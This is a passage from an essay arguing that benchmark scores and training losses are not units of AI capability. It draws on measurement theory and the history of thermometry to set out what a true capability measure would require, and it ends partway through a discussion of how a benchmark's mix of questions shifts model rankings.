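# Why benchmark scores and training losses are not units of AI capability, and what a true measure would need

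## When does a number measure something?

People who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) describe how good a system is mainly by its benchmark scores and training loss. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is usually the share of tasks that a system gets right. The training loss is the average error a model makes as it predicts a text piece by piece. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, researchers plot losses against the computing power used in training, and investors and regulators read both as signs of how capable AI has become. But both numbers summarize performance on questions or text that somebody selected. Measurement theory, which physicists, psychologists and mathematicians have developed since the late nineteenth century, studies when a number can stand for more than the count or average it came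 from.

Running two models on a test and counting their correct answers is enough to show which one scores higher. If model A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 30, we can also say that A gave twice as many correct answers, because a count has a true zero and its unit is not arbitrary. To say that A is twice as capable as B, we would need capability to come in amounts that have meaningful ratios, and the number of correct answers to be proportional to those amounts. On a harder test, A might answer 20 questions correctly and B only 2, so the ratio of their scores would rise from two to ten even though neither model had changed.

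### Scale types and meaningful claims

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from a dispute about whether human sensation can be measured. The British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide the question in 1932. Its 19 members used a scale of loudness as their example, and they still disagreed in their final report of 1940, mostly about what "measurement" means. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, who had helped devise the loudness scale, replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that there are several kinds of measurement. He classified scales by which changes to their numbers preserve everything the scale conveys. Later theorists call these changes admissible transformations.

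| Scale | Admissible transformations | What carries meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Same or different | Numbers on football players |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Also more or less | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | Also comparisons of differences | Celsius and Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | Also ratios | Length, mass |

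In *Basic Measurement Theory*, Suppes and Zinnes (1963) turned the classification into a test: a numerical statement is meaningful if and only if no admissible transformation changes whether it is true. The statement that 2°C is twice as hot as 1°C fails this test. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 35.6 and 33.8, a ratio of about 1.05, because the ratio depends on where the scale puts zero, and that choice is arbitrary. Ratios of temperature differences pass. In an example from Suppes and Zinnes, the highest temperatures on three successive days are 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, so the first rise is 0.95 times the second. Converting to Celsius changes the temperatures and the size of each rise, but the first rise is still 0.95 times the second.

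The test applies to whole statements and does not ban particular sums. Comparing the mean temperatures of January and February is legitimate, even though it involves adding interval-scale numbers, because the arbitrary zero drops out of the comparison. Comparing means can go wrong on an ordinal scale, where the steps have no fixed size. Suppose a judge uses such a scale to grade two pieces of work from each of two models. Model A gets a 2 and an 8, for a mean of 5, and model B gets a 4 and a 5, for a mean of 4.5. Changing the 8 to a 6 keeps all the grades in the same order, but it lowers A's mean to 4 and puts B ahead.

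Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal, though he thought they were meant to approximate interval scales. He did not want to forbid averaging ordinal data, because it often leads to useful results. The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson went further in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*. They objected to using the four scale types to guide the design of statistical software, which they thought ignored decades of work in data analysis. Their complaint is fair when applied to choosing a statistical method, but "twice as capable" is a claim about an amount, so it still needs a scale on which ratios of amounts exist.

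### How length gets its ratio scale

A list of scale types does not show which type a particular scale is. Stevens accepted any consistent rule for assigning numbers. The physicist Norman Campbell, a member of the British committee, wanted evidence that the arithmetic corresponds to something one can do with the objects. David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky set out the representational theory of measurement in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). Their theory also requires evidence but accepts more kinds of it than Campbell did, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains. On this theory, to measure is to map objects and the observable relations between them to numbers, so that relations between the numbers mirror relations between the objects. The theorist proves that such a mapping exists whenever the objects meet certain conditions,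 and then proves how many other mappings would serve equally well. The second proof fixes the scale type, so whether a scale is ordinal or ratio is a discovery about the objects rather than something one can declare.

Length is the standard case. Put two rods side by side with one end flush, and the one that sticks out at the other end is longer. Put two rods end to end, and they make a third. Write a ∘ b for rods a and b joined in this way. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, state what a measure of length f has to satisfy:

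- f(a) ≥ f(b) exactly when a is at least as long as b;
- f(a ∘ b) = f(a) + f(b).

Such an f exists only if rods meet certain conditions, most of which we can test by experiment. Joining a to b must give the same length as joining b to a. When we join three rods, the total length must not depend on which two we join first. If a is longer than b, it must stay longer when the same rod is added to both, and a rod joined to its own copy must make something longer than itself. Two further conditions are harder to check by hand. Enough copies of any short rod, laid end to end, must be longer than any given long rod, and there must be rods small enough to fill the gap between two unequal ones.

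We can then assign numbers to lengths by counting copies of a rod u, whose length we set to 1. If seven copies of rod a, end to end, reach past 24 copies of u but not past 25, the length of a lies between 24/7 and 25/7, and using more copies narrows the range as far as one likes. Squaring all the lengths would preserve their order but not their addition, since rods of 2 and 3 join to make 5, but their squares, 4 and 9, do not add up to 25. The composition rule, which gives the measure of a combined object from the measures of its parts, therefore allows only rescaling by a constant, such as halving every number by starting from a rod twice as long as u. "Twice as long" means that two copies of the shorter rod reach exactly as far as the longer one.

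AI systems have no obvious counterpart. Two copies of a model can vote or divide the work, and the pair may do better on some tasks and no better on others, but there is no accepted rule for calculating the pair's capability from the capabilities of its members. Even the claim that systems can be ordered by capability needs evidence. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes starting from the relation "is at least as capable as" and mapping it to "greater than or equal to" among numbers, but warns that the theoretical basis for ordering such attributes can be tenuous. The mapping can exist only if any two systems are comparable and the relation is transitive. Suppose three tests rank three models as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. If "more capable" means "better on most tests", then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No assignment of numbers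 can represent this cycle. Averaging the scores would remove it, but that requires deciding how much each test counts.

### Measurement where nothing can be joined

Campbell concluded from cases like length that fundamental measurement is impossible unless objects combine in a way that behaves like addition. This would rule out fundamental measurement of sensations, since nobody can lay them end to end. Temperature was already an awkward case, because pouring together two cups of water at 40 degrees does not produce water at 80. In 1964 Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a general way around the difficulty, called additive conjoint measurement. It applies when two factors jointly produce an effect that can be ordered. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, temperature and pressure together determine the volume of a gas, and the order of the volumes alone is enough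 to construct scales for temperature and pressure.

A test has the same layout. The two factors are the solver and the task, and the effect is the chance of success. The aim is to assign each solver a number (its ability) and each task a number (its easiness) so that ranking all solver–task pairs by the sum of their two numbers gives the same order as ranking them by success rate. This is possible only if the order of solvers is the same on every task and the order of tasks is the same for every solver. Luce and Suppes point out that this condition is not enough, and the following invented success rates show why.

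| | Task x (hard) | Task y (medium) | Task z (easy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Model Q | 25% | 45% | 50% |
| Model R | 30% | 60% | 80% |

Every row rises from left to right and every column rises from top to bottom, so the models rank in the same order on every task. Suppose that abilities P, Q, R and easiness values x, y, z did exist. Model R does better on y than Q does on z (60 against 50), so R + y ≥ Q + z. Model Q does better on x than P does on y (25 against 20), so Q + x ≥ P + y. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling Q and y, which appear on both sides, gives R + x ≥ P + z. Model R must therefore do at least as well on the hard task as P does on the easy one. But in the table R does worse, 30 against 40, so no such values exist.

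This is the test of double cancellation, and the table fails it. No abilities and easiness values can reproduce the order of the nine cells. Rescaling the percentages without changing their order would not help, because the argument depends only on that order. If P had succeeded on the easy task 28% of the time, abilities of 0, 3.5 and 5 for P, Q and R and easiness values of 0, 3 and 4 for x, y and z would reproduce the order. Other numbers with different spacing would also fit the nine cells. The spacing becomes definite only when solvers and tasks vary in fine enough steps and meet a condition like the one for rods, that enough short ones laid end to end will exceed any long one.

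When all the conditions hold, the result is an interval scale. The only admissible transformations are multiplying all abilities and easiness values by a common positive factor and shifting the zero of each set. It is then meaningful to say that the step from P to Q is larger than the step from Q to R, but not that P is "twice as able" as Q. Raising a constant to the power of each ability gives positive numbers that multiply where the old ones added. These may look like a ratio scale, but multiplying the abilities by a factor raises the new numbers to that power, so a ratio of two can become four.

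Benchmark results rarely undergo this kind of check. Luce and Suppes regard counting right answers on ability tests as neither a branch nor a forerunner of representational measurement, because no one specified conditions that the answers had to meet. The check is also harder to apply than it looks in the table. The conditions concern exact order, but observed success rates come from a limited number of attempts, so a gap between 25% and 20% may be luck.

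### Michell's objection

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell argues against reading test scores as measurements. In physics, to measure is to estimate the ratio of a magnitude to a unit of the same kind, which presupposes that the attribute has magnitudes with an additive structure. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, Michell (1997) argues that this presupposition is an empirical hypothesis and may be false of any given attribute. A quantitative science therefore has a scientific task, finding out whether the attribute is quantitative, and an instrumental task, devising ways to measure it. Michell holds that psychologists skipped the first task. Of the 44 psychology books he checked in one university library, 39 defined measurement with a variant of Stevens's formula, the assignment of numerals to things according to a rule, and none gave a definition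 resembling the physicists'.

Michell accepts indirect evidence that an attribute is quantitative, so abilities need not be joined end to end as lengths can be. He notes that the evidence for temperature and density is entirely indirect. He objects that psychologists have not looked for such evidence. He sharpened this criticism in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (2000), where he calls a science pathological when its practitioners accept a hypothesis without seriously trying to test it and then ignore the omission. In a review of Michell's work, the statistician Cosma Shalizi accepts the criticism for Charles Spearman's theory that a test score is the sum of a general ability and an ability specific to the subject. Shalizi agrees that conjoint measurement can test a theory of that form.

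The main reply, Borsboom and Mellenbergh's *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* (2004), accepts the charge for classical test theory but rejects it for item response theory. Classical test theory defines a person's true score as the average over an endless series of imagined repetitions of the test, so no data could ever contradict it. Item response theory is a family of statistical models that infer each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right answers. Without any allowance for chance, even an ordinal scale would require everyone who solves a hard question to solve all the easier ones too, and few if any psychological tests meet that demand. Item response models replace this strict rule with probabilities, and one of them, the Rasch model, is a probabilistic version of additive conjoint measurement. Researchers also check these models against data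 and regularly reject them. Borsboom and Mellenbergh admit that each check tests several assumptions together: that ability is a quantity, that only one ability is at work, and that a particular curve links ability to the chance of success. They consider this normal in science, where no hypothesis is tested in isolation.

In *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (2004), Michell replied that he was criticizing psychometricians, not their models, and that what an experiment tests depends on what the experimenter already accepts. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), he still held that item response modellers had not seriously tested the hypothesis. Vessonen sees less of a conflict, and argues in *The Complementarity of Psychometrics and the Representational Theory of Measurement* that the two approaches contribute different things to the same goal.

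Borsboom and Mellenbergh seem right that a test of a package of assumptions is still a test, but it supports only the package as a whole. With noisy data, several packages that space the abilities differently may fit about equally well. The claim that one gap is larger than another then depends on the assumed curve as much as on the answers. Truong and Koyejo (2026), in *AI Measurement Science*, observe that public rankings of AI models report scores without specifying the scale on which they are defined. Until someone gives evidence that the intervals on that scale are equal, such scores support at most a ranking of the models.

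### Capability, performance and three kinds of invariance

To order AI systems is to order them by some property, and performance and capability are different properties. Performance is how a system does on one set of tasks under one set of conditions, while capability is what it would do across tasks of varying demand, including the many it has never been given. Benchmark scores record performance, but the people who quote them usually want to know capability. Capability is then the measurand, the term in metrology (the science of measurement) for the quantity a measurement is meant to determine.

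Construct validity is the evidence that a test measures the property it is named after. Truong and Koyejo stress that test data alone cannot establish validity, since quite different underlying structures can produce the same answers, so researchers have to gather several kinds of evidence. A test can also lose its validity. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives the example of contamination, in which material from a benchmark gets into a model's training data. A benchmark that worked well for the old version of a system is then useless for comparing it with the new one, although the questions and marking have not changed. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), the link between the tasks in AI safety tests and the real-world harms they stand for is sometimes assumed without justification.

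A measure of capability should also stay the same when things irrelevant to capability change. Perrier asks for this invariance in general terms. Three kinds of invariance matter for AI, and arguments about benchmarks often fail to distinguish them.

A measure is substrate-independent if it gives the same value to systems that behave alike, regardless of their hardware, architecture or tokenizer (the component that splits text into the units a language model reads), and whether they are machines or organisms. A neural network's parameter count, the number of adjustable values set during training, is not substrate-independent, because two networks of different sizes can behave the same way. However, it does not depend on the choice of test or on which other networks exist.

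A measure is task-independent if its value does not change when one fair sample of tasks replaces another. The percentage of right answers is not task-independent, since models A and B scored 60 and 30 on the easier test but 20 and 2 on the harder one. Anyone who proposes a task-independent measure has to explain what makes a sample fair.

A measure is population-independent if adding or removing other systems in the comparison doesn't change a system's value. Percentile ranks fail this test, because a model that beats 90% of its rivals this year may beat only half of its rivals next year without any change in its own behaviour. This can happen even if every fair sample of tasks produces the same ranking. Makers of ability tests for people often introduce this dependence deliberately by converting the number of right answers into a position within an age group.

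Accuracy on a fixed test does not depend on the population tested, since a newcomer's results do not change anyone else's percentage. It is also substrate-independent in a weak sense, because any solver that can read the questions and return answers can take the test and be marked with the same key. The stronger sense requires that systems which would behave alike across the whole range of tasks receive the same value, and a test's format or time limit may favour one kind of solver. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), which proposes to place people and AI systems on shared scales, considers a further objection, that difficulty works very differently in the two groups. A person and a language model may both score 70% while finding different questions hard, and only further tasks could show whether they are equally capable.

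## How did physics get units that do not depend on the instrument?

Temperature is the most useful physical comparison for AI capability because we cannot measure it the way we measure length. We observe only its effects, such as mercury rising in a tube. In the seventeenth century, a temperature was little more than a reading on one maker's thermometer. Today the definition of the kelvin, the unit of temperature in the International System of Units (SI), does not depend on any particular thermometer or substance. The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang traced this change in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Much of the work on measuring temperature came before anyone had a sound theory of heat.

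### Making the fixed points fixed

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each thermometer maker kept private standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another" (quoted in *Inventing Temperature*, NYU course notes on Chang's book). By the middle of the eighteenth century there were around 30 temperature scales, according to *Anders Celsius and the fixed points of the Celsius scale*. To fix this, makers agreed on fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature, so that makers in different places could mark them on their instruments. They usually chose melting ice and boiling water.

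The boiling point of water was less fixed than people had hoped, and in 1776 the Royal Society of London appointed a committee to investigate. In *The Report of the Committee Appointed by the Royal Society* (1777), Heberden, Planta and colleagues found that even the best thermometer makers marked boiling points that differed by at least two or three degrees Fahrenheit. They identified two main causes. Water boils at a higher temperature when the air pressure is higher, by about 1.6 degrees for an extra inch on the barometer, and makers had no agreed pressure to use. Some makers also heated only the bulb of the thermometer while others heated the whole column of mercury, which could change the reading by a degree and a half.

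The committee's main recommendation was to hang the thermometer in the steam above the water, in a covered pot, with the barometer at 29.8 inches. In steam, the reading hardly changed with the depth of the water, and it never differed by more than a tenth of a degree between fast and slow boiling. Readings from different days still differed, usually by no more than a quarter of a degree, and the committee admitted it did not know why.

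The members also could not agree on why steam was steadier. Henry Cavendish had a theory. Jean-André De Luc, a leading authority on thermometers, doubted it but accepted steam because the trials favoured it, as University of Cambridge's *Is the steam point more fixed than the boiling point?* recounts. De Luc also knew that water does not always boil at the same temperature. Granados Mateo (2026), in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, describes how De Luc spent four weeks shaking the dissolved air out of a flask of water, which then reached 112.2°C before it boiled explosively. Around 1880 the meteorologist John Aitken found a similar problem with steam, which in filtered air can cool below its normal condensation temperature without turning back into water. The steam point had seemed fixed partly because ordinary air is full of dust. It was still a good reference, because people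 who followed the same instructions got nearly the same result.

### Thermometers that agree at both ends

Two fixed points do not make a scale. Suppose we fill three thermometers with mercury, alcohol and water, mark 0 and 100 on each at the freezing and boiling points, and divide the space between into 100 equal parts. The NYU notes give the readings that Chang reports for such instruments side by side:

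| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

All three put these temperatures in the same order but space them differently. The rise from 50 to 100 is as large as the rise from 0 to 50 on the mercury scale, but almost three times as large on the water scale.

Checking which scale is right involves circular reasoning, which Chang calls the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "about laws"). We want to know a quantity X, temperature, but can observe only Y, the height of the liquid. To infer X from Y, we need the law X = f(Y). Finding f by experiment would require pairs of values for X and Y, but we cannot get values for X until we know f. A benchmark score raises the same problem, with the score as Y and capability as X.

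De Luc tried to break the circle by mixing hot and cold water. If he combined equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points, the mixture's true temperature should be halfway between them. On a scale with 80 degrees between the fixed points, a mixture that should have been at 40 read 38.6 on a mercury thermometer, 33.7 on one filled with alcohol and 19.2 on one filled with water. De Luc concluded that mercury was the best liquid for thermometers. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree it warms, and in 1808 the chemist John Dalton objected that nobody had established this. Dalton's own theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, while a rival theory implied that they were cooler. Measuring how much heat water needs per degree would have required a thermometer that everyone already trusted.

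### Regnault's comparability test

In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault asked the easier question of whether thermometers of the same type agree with each other. This test of comparability requires no theory of heat. The only assumption is that a body has a single temperature in a given situation, so if two thermometers give different readings for it, at least one is wrong.

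Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, even though they all read 100°C at the boiling point of water. When an air thermometer, which measures temperature by the pressure of trapped air, read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal glass read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Two air thermometers containing air at different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other up to 340°C. But a thermometer filled with sulphur dioxide differed from an air thermometer by almost three degrees at around 320°C. Regnault decided to use only air thermometers above 100°C.

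The test can expose a bad instrument, but passing it does not show that an instrument gives the true temperature. The NYU notes point out that several types of thermometer could each have passed while disagreeing with one another, or that every type could have failed. Comparability also does not determine how the degrees are spaced. If we replaced every air-thermometer reading by its square divided by 100, the thermometers would still read 0 and 100 at the fixed points and agree closely with one another, but a reading of 50 would become 25.

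Agreement between different kinds of instrument is stronger evidence, because they are less likely to share the same fault. In 1837 the physicist Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with a thermocouple, which uses the electric current across a heated junction of two metals, and got −40.5°C. He had checked the thermocouple against an air thermometer. According to the NYU notes, six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of the same value. Any of these instruments could have been wrong, but it would have been a surprising coincidence for all of them to be wrong by the same amount.

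### Kelvin's two definitions

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, thought Regnault's solution was good enough for practice but not for theory. In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), he pointed out that a strict standard would still have to specify a particular gas at a particular pressure, so its degrees were arbitrary. Experiments had also ruled out De Luc's method by showing that the heat needed to warm a body by one degree varies with temperature.

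Thomson turned to Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. Carnot had compared a heat engine to a water wheel. Heat descends from a hot body to a cold one and produces work on the way. In a perfect engine, which wastes nothing and runs equally well in reverse, the work obtained from a given quantity of heat depends only on the two temperatures, not on whether the engine contains steam or air. Thomson therefore proposed defining the degree so that a unit of heat descending by one degree would produce the same work anywhere on the scale. When his scale and the air thermometer's agreed at 0 and 100, an air-thermometer reading of 200 corresponded to only about 180 on his.

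Carnot had assumed that all the heat entering an engine comes out again at the cold end. James Joule's experiments convinced Thomson that some of it turns into work, and in 1854 Thomson gave a new definition:

T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

Here Q₁ is the heat a perfect engine takes in at temperature T₁, and Q₂ is the heat it gives out at the lower temperature T₂. Such an engine running between 600 and 300 kelvins gives out half the heat it takes in and converts the rest into work. "Twice as hot" now had a physical meaning that did not depend on a substance or an arbitrary zero.

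Neither definition depends on a particular substance, but they space temperatures differently. On the 1854 scale, a unit of heat descending through a small interval dT produces work proportional to dT/T. Equal amounts of work define equal degrees on the 1848 scale, so equal steps on that scale correspond to equal ratios on the 1854 scale. The 1848 scale is therefore a logarithm of the 1854 scale. The step from 100 to 200 kelvins is as large as the step from 200 to 400 on the 1848 scale, but only half as large on the 1854 scale. Independence from the instrument thus did not settle which intervals were equal. Thomson chose the later definition after Joule suggested a relationship that made the new scale closely match the air thermometer, with readings counted from about −273°C. Anyone who proposes a scale of AI capability will face a similar choice, even if every test ranks the models in the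 same order.

A definition also needs a procedure people can carry out, and nobody can build a perfect engine. Joule and Thomson relied instead on the fact that a thermometer filled with an ideal gas would show absolute temperature exactly. They forced real gases through a narrow opening and measured how much the gases cooled, to find out how far they depart from the ideal. The resulting corrections were small. At 300 degrees above melting ice, the air thermometer read about 0.4 degrees too low, according to the NYU notes.

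Measuring the cooling required a thermometer, so the procedure was circular again. In 1887 Hugh Callendar and Henri Louis Le Chatelier dealt with this by successive approximation. They first assumed that the air thermometer was nearly right and used it to estimate the correction. They could then recalibrate the thermometer with that correction, estimate the correction again, and repeat. If the method works, the corrections shrink with each round and thermometers filled with different gases converge on the same values. Chang calls this epistemic iteration, in which scientists use a standard they know to be imperfect to build a better one, which then corrects the first. Each step has to bring an improvement that people can check, but it doesn't have to be certain.

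### Defining the kelvin and realising it

Until 2019, the SI defined the kelvin by a property of water. One kelvin was 1/273.16 of the temperature of water's triple point, where ice, liquid water and vapour exist together in equilibrium. The definition now fixes the Boltzmann constant k, which relates temperature to energy, at exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. One kelvin is then the change in temperature that changes the thermal energy kT by 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules, as the International Bureau of Weights and Measures explains in its *Mise en pratique for the definition of the kelvin in the SI* (2019). Temperature could in principle be measured in joules, but the kelvin remains in use for historical and practical reasons.

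Metrologists had to measure the Boltzmann constant, k, very accurately before they could fix its value. AIST, a Japanese research institute, lists two conditions. The relative uncertainty of k had to be below one part in a million, and at least two fundamentally different methods each had to reach an uncertainty below three parts in a million. The French laboratory LNE used an acoustic thermometer, which measured the speed of sound in a gas at the triple point of water. Measuring k at that temperature tied the new kelvin to the old one, so existing thermometers stayed correct.

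The definition doesn't tell anyone how to measure a temperature. To realise a unit, in BIPM's sense, is to establish the value and uncertainty of an actual quantity of that kind in a way that is consistent with the definition. Any method that meets this standard will do, including these two:

- The speed of sound u in an ideal gas satisfies u² = γkT/m, where m is the average mass of a molecule and γ is a ratio of heat capacities, equal to 5/3 for a gas of single atoms.
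- The random voltage V across an electrical resistor satisfies ⟨V²⟩ = 4kTR Δf, where ⟨V²⟩ is the average squared voltage, R is the resistance and Δf is the width of the frequency band in which one measures it.

An experimenter can measure everything else in either equation and solve for T. Acoustic measurements have confirmed electrical noise measurements with uncertainties of about four parts in a million. This is much stronger evidence than Regnault had, because the instruments share little except the quantity they measure.

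Such experiments are too slow for everyday use, so most laboratories still rely on water. *Kelvin*, from the American standards institute NIST, describes the triple-point cell, a sealed glass cylinder of water whose composition follows an international agreement. Scientists form a layer of ice around a tube in the middle, leave it for at least ten days so that strains in the ice can heal, and then lower a thermometer into the tube. Good cells agree to within about 50 millionths of a kelvin. Until 2019, the temperature they reproduce was defined as exactly 273.16 kelvins, and the Boltzmann constant, k, had an uncertainty. The definition now fixes k instead, which leaves the triple point with an uncertainty of 100 millionths of a kelvin.

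Laboratories mostly use the International Temperature Scale of 1990 to measure temperatures away from the triple point of water. This scale assigns values to a list of freezing points and other reproducible states, and specifies how to interpolate between them. Its values stay the same even when research shows that some are slightly wrong. This does no harm because metrologists publish the differences between the scale and true thermodynamic temperature, so users can correct for them. AI benchmarks are also fixed conventions, but nobody can yet provide similar corrections for the differences between their scores and true capability.

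### Traceability and uncertainty

A factory thermometer can be calibrated without a triple-point cell. Its maker may compare it with a reference thermometer that a calibration laboratory has compared with a better one. A national institute has tested that better thermometer in its cells. Metrologists call the factory's readings traceable because a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects them to a reference. Each calibration adds some uncertainty. Calibration here means working out how an instrument's readings relate to reference values, and adjusting the instrument is a separate step. Traceability applies to a particular result rather than to the instrument, since a well-calibrated thermometer can still give an untraceable reading if someone uses it outside its range.

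The draft fourth edition of metrologists' shared dictionary, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), distinguishes error from uncertainty. Error is the difference between a measured value and a reference value, while uncertainty describes the spread of values that could reasonably be attributed to the quantity being measured. If two independent links in a calibration chain have standard uncertainties of 0.03 and 0.04 degrees, the combined uncertainty is √(0.03² + 0.04²), or 0.05 degrees. The dictionary also defines definitional uncertainty, which arises when the quantity is not described in enough detail. "The temperature of this room" is vague by perhaps a degree because the air is warmer near the ceiling than near the floor, and a better thermometer would not help. "The mathematical ability of this model" is also vague unless someone specifies which mathematics,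 what tools the model can use and how much time it has.

This vocabulary is not entirely settled. According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the joint committee responsible for the dictionary considered redefining uncertainty as the doubt about a value that remains after measurement. Two-thirds of the roughly 450 people who gave an opinion at a 2025 webinar were in favour, but half wanted more justification, and the drafters kept the older, mathematical definition. They also kept the position that ordinal properties are measurable quantities. Michell would not accept that usage, but it describes much successful engineering.

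### Quantities that a procedure defines

A metal's hardness number depends on the test used to measure it. In a Brinell test, a technician presses a hard ball into the metal and divides the force by the area of the dent. A Vickers test uses a diamond pyramid instead. A Rockwell test records how much deeper the indenter sits after a heavy load than it did under a light one. The tests respond differently to how the metal yields, springs back and stiffens as it deforms, so no single formula converts one hardness number into another for all materials. Standards bodies publish conversion tables, but each table applies only to one group of metals. Factories can still use any of the tests to accept or reject a batch of steel, because the procedures are repeatable and laboratories can check their machines on certified test blocks.

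The octane rating of petrol is an even closer parallel to the thermometers. It describes how well a fuel resists knock, the uncontrolled burning that can damage an engine. A laboratory runs the fuel in a standard single-cylinder engine and looks for a blend of two reference liquids, isooctane and heptane, that knocks to the same degree. The percentage of isooctane in the matching blend is the fuel's octane number. The test has two versions, the research method and the motor method. The motor method runs the engine faster and with a hotter mixture of fuel and air. Blends of the two reference liquids get the same number from both methods by definition, but ordinary petrol with a research octane number of 95 typically has a motor octane number of about 85.

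The two methods of measuring octane disagree in the same pattern as mercury and alcohol thermometers did, but nobody is looking for a true octane number. European fuel pumps show the research number, and American pumps show the average of the research and motor numbers. Drivers can choose the right fuel with either figure if the car's manual uses the same one. Neither figure means that 90-octane petrol resists knock twice as well as 45-octane petrol.

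The procedure is part of the definition of quantities like these. People could likewise have treated mercury temperature, alcohol temperature and air temperature as three separate quantities, and the NYU notes list this as one of the positions available at the time. Treating them as one quantity was worthwhile because different instruments could be brought into agreement and because thermodynamics connected their readings to heat and work. Hardness tests have had no comparable success, but engineers still use them.

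A benchmark score can be a respectable quantity of this kind even if capability has no unit like the kelvin. The score then measures performance on the test and need not reflect any general capability. Two reasoning benchmarks that rank models differently would be no more troubling than two hardness tests that rank metals differently. But people who use the score this way have to name the procedure along with the number, as engineers do, and follow it closely enough for other laboratories to get the same result. They also need separate evidence that the score predicts anything outside the test. For example, engineers learned by testing engines that the octane number that better predicts knock on the road depends on the engine.

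In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) observe that AI evaluations rarely specify what quantity they are supposed to measure. They treat a capability as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that may never break. To measure it, researchers would have to propose which features of a task make it demanding, measure those features independently, and record how the chance of success changes with them. Voudouris and colleagues compare the present lack of a theory of those features to early thermometry. The comparison is fair, but capability may not turn out to be a single quantity that many instruments can track, as temperature did. Hardness did not, and experiments on AI systems are needed to find out which of the two capability resembles.

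### Six requirements for a measure of capability

The history of temperature and the practice of metrology suggest six requirements. All but the fifth apply to every measurement. The fourth becomes stricter when people compare differences or ratios, and the fifth matters only when they add measures together.

1. A stated measurand. Whoever reports a number says which quantity it is meant to determine and under what conditions. For a procedure-defined quantity, this includes the procedure.
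2. Invariance across instruments. Instruments that are supposed to measure the same quantity agree within their uncertainties. For an octane number, it is enough that laboratories using the same method agree. A general measure of AI capability would also have to be task-independent.
3. A reproducible reference. People in different places and years can return to the same standard, as they can with a triple-point cell, and compare their instruments with it.
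4. A justified scale type. People have evidence for the kind of claim they make with the numbers, whether it concerns order, differences or ratios.
5. A composition rule where sums are claimed. Anyone who adds the capabilities of several systems has to show that the total describes what they can do together. Ratios do not always require such a rule: temperatures do not add, but Thomson could define their ratios through quantities of heat, which do.
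6. Stated uncertainty. The result comes with a range that reflects the instrument, the reference, the conditions of the test and any vagueness in the measurand.

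## What does a benchmark score depend on besides the model?

A benchmark score is easier to check against these requirements if we write it as a formula. Suppose a test has n questions, and a model has probability pᵢ(c) of answering question i correctly under test setup c. We need probabilities because most models choose their words partly at random and may answer the same question differently the next time. If question i has weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the model's expected score is

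S = w₁p₁(c) + w₂p₂(c) + … + wₙpₙ(c)

In a test of n questions, each question usually has a weight of 1/n, so the score is the share of correct answers. The people who build and run the test choose the questions, the weights and the setup. The setup includes the wording of the prompt, the tools and time the model gets, the software around it and the marking rule. The model affects the score only through its probability of answering each question correctly, which also depends on the setup.

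A real score also depends partly on luck. If testers draw 100 questions at random from a large pool, a model that can solve 60% of the pool will typically score within about five points of 60. Asking more questions reduces this error, but the score would still depend on the test designer's choices even if we knew exactly how likely the model was to solve each question.

### The mix of questions

Suppose model A solves 90% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones, while model B solves 70% and 50%. Their scores depend on how many of the questions are easy:

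| Share of easy questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 66% |
| 60% | 62% | 62% |
| 20% | 34% | 54% |

Model A leads by ten points on the first test and trails by twenty on the last, although neither model has changed. Mathematics and programming have no natural proportion of easy questions, so test designers have to choose one. They often do this without noticing, by collecting whatever problems are available.

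Changing the weights given to different types of question cannot reverse the order of two models if one does at least as well on every type and better on some. The gap between their scores is a weighted sum of the gaps on each type, so if none of those gaps is negative, the total can't be either. If each model is better at something, either one can come out ahead, depending on the weights. The weights also affect the size of the lead, even when they can't change the order. A model that solved 95% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones would beat B on any mix, but its lead could be anywhere from 10 to 25 points.

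This guarantee covers only the types of question that someone has separated. B is better than A at hard questions overall, but A might still be better at hard geometry. The designer may never have considered the feature that matters. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, recalls a well-known finding that image classifiers are much better at recognising cows on grass than on a beach. A classifier's accuracy on cows therefore depends on how many of the photographs show grass, and a designer who sorted them by animal would not have recorded that. Nguyen also describes the "benchmark lottery", the hypothesis that replacing a few tasks can change the ranking of competing methods.

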